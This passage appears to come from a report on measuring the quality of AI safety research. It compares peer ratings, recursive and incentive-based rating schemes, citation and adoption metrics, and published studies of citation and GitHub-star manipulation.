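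Sempere estimated that the second experiment took 20 to 40 hours of people's time, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. He thought practice might reduce this to about one hour per grant. For important decisions, he recommends spending more time and modelling each step by which a grant could have an effect, because others can then challenge individual steps, which they can't do when a rater gives only a ratio such as "33 times as valuable".

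## Asking researchers to rate each other

A peer rating is a score that researchers in a field give to one another or to one another's work. An organiser can collect these ratings in minutes because researchers already have opinions about each other, whereas comparing works in pairs takes hours of reading. The raters know things that outsiders don't, such as which member of a team had the ideas. But they are also the competitors, friends and former students of the people they rate, which can bias their scores.

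### Forms of peer rating

The simplest version is to give each researcher a list of the others and ask them to score each person from 0 to 10. In a field of 100 people, that makes 9,900 ratings. Most researchers will know the work of only a fraction of the people on their list, so they will leave some scores blank or rate people by reputation.

Nominations are quicker than ratings. Each researcher names, say, the three best people in the field. But nominations give no information about anyone below the top, and they favour large groups. Suppose a field of 100 researchers is split into groups of 60 and 40, and everyone in a group names the same three people from that group. The three from the large group get 60 nominations each, and the three from the small group get 40 each. A funder who gave three awards by number of nominations would give them all to the large group, even though both groups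 average 3 nominations per person.

Raters can also score papers or proposals without seeing the authors' names, which reduces the influence of reputation if they can't guess who wrote them. Claire Le Goues and colleagues (2018) studied three software conferences and found that 74 to 90 percent of reviews contained no correct guess of an author. But when Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two other conferences, more than a third admitted to searching online for a paper they were reviewing. In a field of a few hundred people, perhaps six work on a given topic, so a reader who knows the topic can identify the group after reading a page.

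Recursive schemes give highly rated people more influence over everyone else's rating. Google's PageRank applies the same idea to web pages, giving a link more weight if it comes from a page that many others link to.

### What recursion does to two camps

In the simplest recursive rule, everyone starts with a score of 1. The organiser then recalculates each person's score as the average of the ratings she receives, with each rating multiplied by the current score of the person who gave it. After enough rounds, the ratios between scores stop changing, and the scores satisfy

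λ × s_i = (1/N) × sum over all raters j of (s_j × r_ji)

where s_i is the score of person i, r_ji is the rating that j gives to i, N is the number of people, and λ is a constant that is the same for everyone. A set of scores that solves this equation is an *eigenvector* of the table of ratings.

Suppose the camps of 60 and 40 percent each rate their own work 1 and the other camp's work 0.2. The simple averages are:

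- large camp: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68
- small camp: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The ratio is 1.3. Under the recursive rule, this is only the first round. In the second round the members of the large camp have more influence, so the ratio rises to 1.55, then to 1.73 and 1.84, and it settles at 2. With scores of 2 and 1, the equation holds for both camps with λ = 0.64:

- large camp: 0.6 × 2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.2 = 1.28 = 0.64 × 2
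- small camp: 0.6 × 2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.64 = 0.64 × 1

The large camp now has 60 percent of the people but 75 percent of the voting power. The two camps behave identically apart from their size, so the ratings give no reason to think either does better work. In an estimate of effective effort, a newcomer to the small camp counts as 0.84 of an average researcher with simple averages, but only 0.63 with the recursive rule.

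The result depends heavily on the details of the rule. In PageRank, each page divides a fixed amount of influence among the pages it links to. If researchers likewise divided a fixed number of points, the ratio in this example would settle at 1.3, the same as for the simple averages. PageRank also gives every page a small score regardless of its links. These scores usually make up 15 percent of the total, which would lower the ratio to 1.2. An organiser who wants a recursive scheme should therefore give each rater a fixed number of points to divide.

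Without one, the large camp can remove the small camp entirely by lowering its rating of them from 0.2 to 0. The small camp's score then shrinks towards zero relative to the large camp's, even if the small camp still rates the large camp 0.2. The small camp can't do the same. If only the small camp lowers its rating to 0, the ratio of the large camp's score to the small camp's falls from 2 to 1.7. With simple averages, the large camp could raise that ratio to at most 1.7 by lowering its rating to 0.

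Voting on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post their work, is partly recursive. Members earn points called karma when others vote for what they write, and members with more karma cast stronger votes. The forum also holds an annual review, in which members nominate, discuss and vote on posts about a year or more after they appeared. The delay lets voters take into account later work that confirms or contradicts a post. Each further point of support for the same post uses up more of a voter's allowance than the last. But the votes measure what the forum's readers value, and few of those readers will have checked the technical claims.

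### What agreement among respected researchers shows

Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes two ways of judging research. In *direct evaluation*, people see that the research achieves its goal, as when work on cell signalling leads to a successful cancer vaccine. In *eigen-evaluation*, the community agrees that the research is good, with more weight given to the opinions of respected members. These members are respected because others rated their work highly, including before their own opinions carried extra weight.

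Ruby argues that only eigen-evaluation is available for research on aligning superintelligent AI, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Someone may show that a method steers today's models, but it is still a prediction that this is relevant to aligning a superintelligence. Ruby thinks eigen-evaluation is a fine way to proceed without better feedback, and perhaps the best way, but that it leaves a lot more room for error.

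This affects who can succeed in the field. An unknown researcher with an unpopular theory of alignment has to persuade people, whereas an unknown inventor with an unpopular theory of flight could show that it worked by building a machine that flew. Alignment researchers therefore have a stronger incentive to work on whatever is already popular. Newcomers also face more competition for attention than the founders did. Ruby expects that when a field grows too fast for everyone to read everything, name recognition will entrench the leading figures and their views.

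One commenter objected that people can reach a consensus by argument alone. If everyone multiplies 67 by 23 in their head, some will get it wrong, but anyone who doubts the majority's answer can ask for the working and check it without relying on anyone's reputation. Ruby conceded the example but doubted that it extends to anything as hard as alignment research. The first commenter replied that alignment research ought to work exactly this way, and that a consensus based on reputation is a failure. Another commenter thought that a consensus can be very good or awful, depending on how much valid analysis went into each step.

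The strength of a set of endorsements depends on how many of the raters examined the work independently. Suppose a paper has a serious flaw, and a careful reader has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If five respected researchers read it independently, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.3^5, or about 0.2 percent. If one reads it and the other four trust her, the chance is 30 percent. An organiser sees five endorsements in both cases, and can tell the cases apart only by asking each rater whether she has read the work and by collecting the ratings before anyone sees the others'.

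Even five careful readers can show only that the work survives the objections they thought of. If all five share a premise about the way dangerous AI systems will behave, their agreement isn't evidence for that premise.

### Whether standing tracks accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports the most direct test of peer ratings. The researchers ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in fields such as public health, biosecurity and weed ecology. The experts briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed their answers, and answered again.

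Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy by the average distance between an expert's best guesses and the truth. In the table, the signs of the correlations are reversed so that a positive correlation means the more highly rated experts were more accurate.

| Workshop | Experts with peer ratings | Peer rating and self-rating | Peer rating and accuracy, before discussion | Peer rating and accuracy, after discussion |
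|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

People agreed closely about who the experts were. Even in workshops where most participants were strangers and based their ratings on introductions of about a minute each, the ratings closely matched people's ratings of themselves. The raters seem to have relied on credentials, since peer ratings rose with years of experience in every workshop (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84). Agreement this strong would look like excellent reliability in a set of quality weights, even where the raters knew little about each other.

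None of the twelve correlations with accuracy is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, and that the only way to find the accurate experts is to test them. Some supporters of performance weights go further and say that in a few studies experts' rankings of each other were *negatively* correlated with performance. These workshops don't bear that out as a general rule, because nine of the twelve correlations point the other way. (The original figures are easy to misread, as a minus sign there means that the highly rated experts were closer to the truth. Burgman and colleagues themselves describe the first result from workshop 3 as a weak link between reputation and *better* performance, which by their own definition is backwards.)

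The workshops were also too small to detect a modest link between standing and accuracy. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, and with 13 people about 0.55. Pooling all six workshops gives a correlation of 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after it, each with a 95 percent interval from roughly zero to 0.37. Ten or fewer questions also give an imprecise measure of a person's accuracy, which makes any real link look weaker. Standing probably predicts accuracy slightly, explaining perhaps 4 percent of the differences between people.

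An organiser can do better by averaging the group's answers than by relying on the most highly rated person. The average of the answers given after discussion roughly matched or beat that person's first answers in every workshop except workshop 5, where the top-rated person was the second most accurate individual and slightly beat the average.

The Great Barrier Reef study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), similarly found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age, affiliation or route of recruitment among the 76 people who answered its first round of questions, even though 18 of them had been recommended by another participant. The 54 people who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. A minimum requirement like this may be useful for choosing raters, even if finer distinctions of rank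 aren't. Choosing people by conventional markers of status also often tilts a panel towards older people and men, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (2022).

All of this evidence is about how well people estimate facts, while a quality weight is meant to reflect how well they do research. Someone who guesses badly at the number of frogs in a wetland may still design excellent experiments. The studies are therefore better evidence about whose judgement to trust, which a recursive scheme depends on, than about whose work is good.

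### Weights from citations within a panel

Researchers also rate each other informally when they decide whom to cite. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, gave each member of an expert panel a weight based on how many papers by other members cited her. They ignored self-citations, which in most cases outnumbered citations from the rest of the panel. They compared these weights with equal weights and with Cooke's performance weights on seven panels from a study of nuclear accidents, each with four to eight experts and 8 to 55 calibration questions. The scores are the product of calibration and information, so higher is better.

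| Panel | Citations counted | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 130 | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| Internal dosimetry | 180 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.64 |
| Soil and plants | 78 | 0.00000008 | 0.00000007 | 0.0000014 |
| Animals | 202 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Wet deposition | 37 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Dry deposition | 37 | 0.061 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
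| Dispersion | 62 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 0.38 |

Performance weights won on every panel, but again on the same questions that the analysts had used to set them. Comparing citation weights with equal weights avoids this problem. Cooke and colleagues count four wins for citation weights across the seven panels. By these scores they won five, but on one of those panels, soil and plants, both methods failed and scored almost the same. In slides for a talk hosted by RFF, a research institute in Washington, Cooke stated more bluntly that citation-based weights do not perform better.

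In the dispersion panel, weighting by citations gave 65 percent of the weight to the expert who also did best on the calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues compared the experts' order by citations with their order by performance in every panel except soil and plants. The two orders roughly matched in two panels, were reversed in one, and showed no clear relationship in the rest.

The reversal came in the panel on early health effects, where citation weights scored 32 times worse than equal weights. Each of the seven experts was badly calibrated, but the equally weighted pool was acceptable, probably because the experts' errors differed and the pool spread its probability more widely. The citation weights lost much of that benefit by giving three people 87 percent of the weight. They gave none to the expert with the highest combined score, whom no other panellist had cited. When Cooke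 and colleagues removed this expert from the panel, the calibration score of the equally weighted pool fell from 0.09 to 0.03, and that of the performance-weighted pool fell from 0.39 to 0.02.

Dropping three uncited experts did help in the wet deposition panel, where it raised the calibration of equal weights from 0.003 to 0.05. Because the results are so inconsistent, a funder shouldn't use citations within a field to decide whom to consult, and the uncited expert is a good argument for keeping outsiders on a panel.

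### When raters have something to gain

The workshop participants had little reason to lie about each other, but people who compete for the same grants have more reason to. The effect of a dishonest rating depends mainly on how many others rate the same person. If all 100 members of a field rate everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, one of them can lower a rival's average by about 0.01 at most. If each proposal gets three reviews, one reviewer can lower the proposal's average by up to about 0.33.

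*Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment on the effects of competition. Participants drew pictures on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions, and reviewed each other's submissions. In the competitive version, the successful artists in an exhibition had to share its prize. Competition made the pictures more innovative and diverse, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. The team then collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from people online who had no stake in the game. Reviewers in the competitive version rejected more pictures, but the ones they accepted were no better on average by these ratings, because they also rejected more of the good ones.

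Stefan Thurner and Rudolf Hanel (2011) simulated a journal where some referees have no interest in seeing work better than their own in print. They found that even a small fraction of such referees greatly lowers the quality of what the journal accepts. The simulation depends on its assumptions, but its result matches the experiment's.

Raters can also collude. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described a group of researchers who told each other the titles of their conference submissions, which broke the anonymity rules. They then volunteered to review each other's papers and gave them high scores. Collusion is easier in a small field, where the same few people review for most workshops and can often guess who wrote each paper.

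Fear of retaliation pushes ratings up too. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other openly, and Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels (2013) found that people often responded to a bad rating by giving one back. Keeping ratings secret is the obvious remedy, but an author may still be able to guess from a low average who rated her badly. If only five people are qualified to judge her topic and four of them are her friends, she will probably guess that the low rating came from the fifth.

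### Splitting the raters

One defence is to make sure that no researcher's ratings can affect her own result. This takes more than leaving out self-ratings, because a researcher can also rise in the ranking by marking down her rivals.

Noga Alon, Felix Fischer and colleagues (2011) showed in *Sum of Us* that no rule without an element of chance can prevent people's votes from affecting their own results and still guarantee a reasonable choice. Suppose Ann and Bob approve of each other, and the rule has to choose one of them. Say it chooses Ann. If Bob then withdraws his approval of her, his own result mustn't change, so the rule must still choose Ann, who now has no votes, over Bob, who has one.

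Their solution is to split the field into random groups and choose each group's winners using only votes from outside that group. For example, to select ten people from a field of 100, the organiser makes two groups of 50, and each group picks five people from the other. The drawback is that the best people may not be evenly spread. If seven of the top ten fall into one group, two of them miss out. On average, only about 1.2 of the top ten would lose their place this way.

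The method doesn't need anonymity, so it still works when everyone recognises everyone's work. But it only stops people from helping *themselves*. Two friends in different groups can agree to vote for each other, and camps can still favour their own members. An organiser might try to prevent deals by putting friends and co-authors in the same group. In the two-camp field, however, that would eventually put each camp in its own group, where only its opponents would judge it, and everybody would get a 0.2.

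### Paying for agreement

Observatories receive more requests for telescope time than their reviewers can handle. In 2009 Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari proposed that every applicant should rank several of the other applicants' proposals. The observatory would combine these rankings into one list, then move an applicant's own proposal up a little if her ranking was close to the combined one. The US National Science Foundation tried a version in 2013 with proposals on sensor research, asking each applicant to review seven other proposals.

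The bonus discourages careless reviews and crude attempts to lower a rival's rating, and it works reasonably well if people mostly share the same standards. It is the defence least suited to a field with two camps, because it rewards members of the minority for abandoning their opinion. The combined list puts the large camp's work first, at 0.68 against 0.52, so a member of the small camp loses her bonus if she honestly ranks her own camp's work higher. If everyone in the small camp copies the large camp's ratings, the averages become 1 and 0.2, so the ratio rises from 1.3 to 5 and the raters agree perfectly.

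### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec designed a payment that doesn't simply favour the majority, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She earns

ln(actual share of her answer / predicted share of her answer) + sum over all answers of actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)

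The predicted share in the first term is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. This term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions and is zero if hers are exactly right.

Suppose researchers are asked which camp's agenda is more useful, and 40 percent name the small camp's, but everyone had predicted 30 percent. Those who named it score ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 on the first term, while the others score ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15. Both groups lose 0.02 for their predictions. Prelec proved that answering honestly maximizes a person's expected score if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Under that last condition, someone who holds a view tends to think it more common than other people do, so she expects its actual share to exceed the group's prediction.

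Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) used this method to ask more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. The incentive, which only some respondents had, was a donation to charity that depended on their score. Of those with the incentive, 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the rest.

The method works badly in a small field for two reasons. First, members of AI safety's main camps know roughly how large each camp is. If everyone correctly predicts 40 percent, the first term is ln(1) = 0 for every answer, so an honest answer scores no higher than a dishonest one. Second, a camp can collude. If its members all predict 10 percent for their own answer while the others still predict 30 percent, the geometric mean falls to 19 percent. Each member then gains 0.73 from the first term and loses 0.31 on her prediction, which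 raises her total from 0.27 to 0.42. The truth serum is better suited to questions where people don't know what their colleagues think, such as how many of them privately doubt a famous result.

### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Weijie Su's *isotonic mechanism* (2021) uses what authors know about their own papers, such as which one they rushed, without asking them to judge anyone else's. Each author ranks her own submissions before she sees the reviews. The organiser then adjusts the review scores to follow her order, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

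For example, suppose an author ranks her papers A, B, C from best to worst, and the reviewers give them 5, 7 and 3. The scores for A and B contradict her ranking, so both are replaced by their average, 6. The total stays at 15, so an author can't raise her overall score by ranking dishonestly. Su proved that an author does best by being honest if her benefit from a paper rises faster and faster with its score. This is plausible for prizes and invited talks, but less so if every paper above a fixed threshold gets the same reward. With a threshold of 6.5, B would be accepted on its original score but rejected if she ranked her papers honestly.

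At the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, 1,342 authors ranked their own submissions, 2,592 in total. The rankings didn't affect any decisions. Su and colleagues (2024) found that review scores adjusted using the rankings were better than the raw scores at estimating what independent reviewers would give. They recommend starting with cautious uses, such as helping to choose award winners. In a follow-up, they found that the papers authors ranked highest later received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest.

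The mechanism still works in a small field, because it doesn't depend on anonymity and gives an author no opportunity to harm a rival. But it only compares papers by the same author. It can't show whether one researcher's work is worth more than another's, or correct a bias against a whole camp, because the total score of each author's papers stays the same. It also requires authors to have several papers, and many AI safety researchers produce only one or two a year. It could still help an analyst who has already given a researcher a weight and wants to divide it among that researcher's projects.

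### Keeping the camps' ratings apart

None of these schemes solves the problem of the two camps, where everyone is honest and the larger group still comes out ahead. A simpler approach is to average the ratings within each camp before comparing them. In the example, this gives a table with 1 and 0.2 in the first row and 0.2 and 1 in the second. The table shows that the two camps' ratings mirror each other, and that the ratio of 1.3 came entirely from the camps' sizes.

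Separate averages also show which researchers both camps respect. Suppose the large camp gives most of the small camp's researchers 0.15 but gives one of them 0.6, and her own camp rates her highly too. The two camps disagree about which topics matter, so their agreement about her is more likely to reflect skill. A camp could abuse this by giving high ratings to its opponents' weakest researchers, but low ratings from those researchers' own camp would reveal the abuse.

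Somebody has to decide who belongs to which camp, and researchers who work with both sides won't fit neatly into either. The organiser can let people choose their own camp or can group them by whom they rate highly. Either way, the organiser can check whether moving these researchers from one camp to the other changes the results.

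## Citations, adoption and automated scores

Using citation counts, download figures or scores from language models, one analyst with a database can weight ten thousand papers in an afternoon, without the researchers' time that panels, paired comparisons and peer ratings need. Someone still has to choose the database, the boundaries of the field and the formula, so the results are less objective than they look, and some of the numbers can be bought.

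### From citations to a weight

Papers in large fields collect citations faster than papers in small ones, and older papers have had longer to collect them. An analyst therefore first divides each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year. She then splits this adjusted count among its authors, adds up each person's shares, and divides by the time the work took.

Suppose a 2023 paper with three authors has 60 citations and the average is 20. Its adjusted score is 3, so each author gets 1. One of them also wrote a 2025 paper alone, with 4 citations against an average of 5, which adds 0.8 to her score. If the two papers took her two years, her weight is 0.9 per year. Without the split, each of the three authors would get the full 3, and the first paper would count as 9 in the field's total. Equal shares are crude, since one author may have done nearly all the work.

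The relative citation ratio (RCR) is a well-known version of the adjusted score. Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, developed it at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH):

RCR = the paper's citations per year / expected citations per year in its field

A paper's field here means its co-citation network, which is all the papers cited alongside it. A paper with an RCR of 1 gets about as many citations as a typical NIH-funded paper in its field. Defining fields this way suits topics that don't fit any journal category, but it also lets the comparison group change. If machine learning researchers start citing a safety paper next to famous papers on language models, those papers join its network and the expected citation rate goes up. The safety paper's RCR can then fall even though more people are using it.

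*A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)* (Janssens, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) lists earlier complaints that the RCR lacks a theoretical model, is hard to inspect and agrees poorly with some peer evaluations. In *Additional support for RCR* (2017), Hutchins, Hoppe and colleagues call Janssens and colleagues' own objections unfounded, but they agree that no citation measure is very informative about very recent papers. Their online tool gives no RCR for papers from the previous calendar year. It also covers only biomedical literature, so an analyst of AI safety would have to calculate the RCR from other data.

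The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone with ten papers cited ten times each has an h-index of 10, and someone with three papers cited a thousand times each has an h-index of 3. If two researchers each have ten papers with ten citations apiece, their combined h-index is still 10. The h-index is therefore useless for adding up effective effort, because it can stay the same when the amount of work doubles.

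The RCR measures citations on a ratio scale, so a paper with an RCR of 6 is cited at twice the relative rate of one with an RCR of 3. To turn the RCR into a quality weight, the analyst has to assume how contribution grows with citations, because the citation data can't determine this. If contribution is proportional to citations, a paper with 100 times the normal citation rate is worth 100 normal papers, but if it grows with the square root, the paper is worth only 10.

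### How well citations match expert judgement

The best evidence comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels rate British universities' research from one star to four. The government uses the ratings to distribute money. In 2017–18, each four-star publication from the 2014 round brought in about £10,000 and each three-star about £2,000.

*The Metric Tide* (2015), a review for HEFCE, the funding council that ran the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework, compared citations with the peer-review panels' ratings of individual papers and found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Most earlier studies had found correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 or higher. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) attributes much of the gap to the earlier studies having compared whole departments or institutions rather than individual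 papers.

For each field in the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), Traag and Waltman compared the share of an institution's papers that reviewers gave four stars, the top rating, with the share that were among the 10 percent most cited in their field and year. The correlation was above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and public health, but only 0.39 in mathematics. In physics, switching from reviewers to citations would change the typical institution's four-star share by just under 3 percentage points. The average share across all fields is about 30 percent. Traag and Waltman estimate that a second panel of reviewers would have changed the physics share by about 2 points. That estimate comes from a simulation with assumed levels of disagreement, because nobody has run the REF twice on the same papers.

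Agreement is better for institutions because errors about single papers can cancel out. Suppose a paper's citations and its expert rating both reflect the average quality of its department, plus independent noise. If the correlation for single papers is r, the correlation between department averages over n papers is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, this gives 0.81 for ten papers per department and 0.96 for fifty.

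But averaging only helps if the groups differ by more than chance. If we assigned the same papers to groups at random, the correlation between the groups' averages would stay at 0.3, however large the groups were. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that a whole group shares. If an institute works on a fashionable topic, all its papers get extra citations, so an average over fifty papers overstates its quality as much as an average over five.

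Citation weights are therefore safer for groups than for individuals. An analyst could use citations to estimate the total contribution of a department of forty, then ask insiders how to divide it among the members. Many AI safety organisations publish too few papers a year even for this, so she would have to pool papers from several years or from several organisations working on similar topics.

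High correlations between totals can also be misleading. Traag and Waltman generated two unrelated sets of scores, multiplied both by the same widely varying institution sizes, and got a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. In real data for mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.39 for shares to 0.96 for totals. Effective effort is a total, so citations may seem to predict it very well when they mostly reflect headcount.

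All of these comparisons come from an exercise in which reviewers' judgments determined the funding. If citations had determined it, universities would have had a reason to try to raise their citation counts, and the agreement might not have lasted. *The Metric Tide* also raised the problem of perverse incentives, but Traag and Waltman set it aside to focus on the statistics.

### Why AI safety is a hard case for citations

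The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has the broadest public figures on AI safety papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

These figures describe a much larger field than the one most funders of AI safety have in mind. The roughly 600 people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 would each have had to write more than twelve articles a year to produce 7,500. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the definition is deliberately broad and includes bias, explainability and robustness to bad data. A trained classifier applies it to millions of articles. The definition excludes research agendas, and a paper is less likely to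 qualify if its main contribution is to reframe a problem. The count therefore includes a routine paper on biased training data in full but could give no weight to a paper that persuades fifty people to work on a neglected danger.

A minority of papers also accounts for most of the citations. In the 2019–2024 data in ETO's *AI safety*, Carnegie Mellon University has 646 articles with an average of 90 citations. Its 126 highly cited articles average 366, so a fifth of the articles account for 79 percent of the citations. The university's weight therefore depends heavily on whether the classifier handles these articles correctly. ETO also credits an article to every organisation with an author on it, so adding up the organisations' totals counts joint work more than once.

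Citations accumulate slowly compared with the growth of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted safety papers at three major machine learning conferences and found 9 in 2019, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three 2026 conferences still to come. About three-quarters of the safety papers since 2019 appeared in the last two years, too recently for their citation counts to be very informative. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from 2026, extends the almanac's data only to 2024.

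**Citation counts miss some work.** AI safety researchers publish many of their ideas as forum posts, which other researchers often mention without a formal citation or not at all. Developers put other results in system cards, the reports released with a new AI model that describe its abilities and safety tests. ETO's data leave out non-public research, so work that stays inside a company counts as zero. Preprints do get cited, but a database may treat a preprint and its conference version as two papers and split the citations between them.

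**Relevance.** Most of the people who could cite a safety paper don't work on safety. Suppose one paper, on making language models follow instructions, has 400 citations, 20 from safety researchers and 380 from people who want better products. Another, on detecting deception, has 40 citations, 35 of them from safety researchers. The second paper has a tenth as many citations as the first, but more from within the field. Citations from the field are probably the better guide to relevance, but to count them the analyst has to decide which citing papers are about safety. That brings the disagreement between the field's camps back into the calculation, and the larger camp will still cite its own work more.

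Adjusting for the field compares instruction-following papers with one another and deception papers with one another, so it may help with the skill weight. It doesn't measure how much either topic matters, so the analyst has to get the relevance weight somewhere else.

### Counting use instead of mentions

An adoption metric counts how often others use a method, dataset or tool. Downloads are the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence, because automated systems can download the same package thousands of times. Code reuse is stronger evidence because it shows that someone has built software that depends on the work. A test result in a system card shows that a developer spent staff time on the test and was willing to publish the outcome. Standards appear last, after years, and tend to describe a practice without naming the paper it came from.

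Reinforcement learning from human feedback went from a safety paper to general use. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a model to predict the answers, then used its predictions to reward the system. About 900 answers were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI reported using the method on its language model GPT-3. People preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November, and other developers soon described the same technique in their reports.

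An adoption count would have given the 2017 paper almost no weight in 2019 and one of the highest weights in the field by 2023, because the method now made a product people wanted. Researchers still disagree about how much it reduces the dangers that originally motivated it, and some think its main effect was to speed up the commercial race. A count of users can't settle that disagreement, because companies would have adopted the method regardless of its effect on those dangers.

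Companies have less reason to adopt a method that only reduces risk. Suppose one method makes a model more helpful and slightly safer, while another catches rare attempts at sabotage but makes the model 20 percent slower. The first will spread quickly, but the second may spread only after an accident or a new law, even if it prevents much more harm. An analyst can partly correct for this by giving a method more credit when developers gave up more to use it. It also makes sense to exclude a company's use of its own employees' work, since those employees may have put it in the system card themselves.

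Adoption is harder to use as a measure of quality for methods meant for future systems. A method for overseeing AI systems far more capable than their overseers has no users until those systems exist, so its adoption score today is zero however good it is. Low adoption is therefore almost no evidence that this kind of research isn't useful, even though high adoption is some evidence that work is useful.

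Adoption counts also have a small range because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A count of system cards from different developers might run from 0 to 6. A method with a count of 6 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one with 3, and most methods will be tied at 0.

### What fake citations and stars cost

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, tested how easily someone could inflate a citation record. They invented a scientist and a university for him, then had ChatGPT write 20 articles about fake news under his name. The articles cited only one another and some papers that didn't exist. After the team uploaded them to three preprint servers, Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, listed him with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which made him its 36th most cited scientist on fake news.

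The team then bought him 50 more citations for $300, or $6 each, from a company that advertised a "booster" service. A hundred would have cost $500. The citations came from five papers, four of which appeared within 33 days and the fifth after 40 days.

In the team's survey of faculty at ten top universities, most respondents considered citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60 percent of those who did got them mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, however. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, reports that Google still appeared to have taken no action a year later.

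A $6 fake citation raises a paper's weight far more in a small field. Suppose a paper has an average number of citations for its subfield and its author adds 20 fake ones, which cost $120 at the service's prices. If the subfield's average is 10, the paper goes from 10 citations to 30 and its weight triples. If the average is 200, it goes from 200 to 220 and its weight rises by 10 percent. In a subfield of only 20 papers, the fake citations also raise the average from 10 to 11, so the paper's weight is 30/11 = 2.7 and the weight of every other paper with 10 citations drops from 1 to 0.91.

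Four friendly research groups can produce the same shift without fraud or payment if each adds five polite references to the others' work. Sellers are also adapting to small buyers. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, describes businesses that used to sell whole papers and now offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose a warning sign called the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations, 99 percent have an index of about 12 or less, while the five most suspicious authors they studied had 23 to 45. But the index would not have flagged the 50 citations the team itself bought, because they all came from five papers and so on their own could raise it to 5 at most.

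Another check is to compare an author's citation counts across databases. In their peak year, the five suspicious authors had 96 percent fewer citations on Scopus, which selects the journals it covers, than on Google Scholar. For similar authors with normal records, the gap was 43 percent. In AI safety, this check could wrongly flag honest researchers who are cited mainly in preprints and forum posts, because most of their citations would also be missing from Scopus.

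An analyst who finds suspicious citations should remove them without assuming that the person who benefits planted them. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake preprints that seem designed to inflate certain researchers' citation counts. The researchers who gained most deny involvement and say they reported the articles themselves.

People can also buy popularity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Users can star a project, and many people treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched all activity on the site from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a month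 of each other.

A study of GitHub found 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that appeared to have run campaigns to get them. At the peak, in July 2024, these projects made up 17 percent of all projects that received at least 50 stars that month. GitHub has since removed 90 percent of the projects, most of which were probably disguised malware. Among the remaining projects, AI and language models were the largest category apart from spam and malware, and many of the projects in that category accompanied academic papers.

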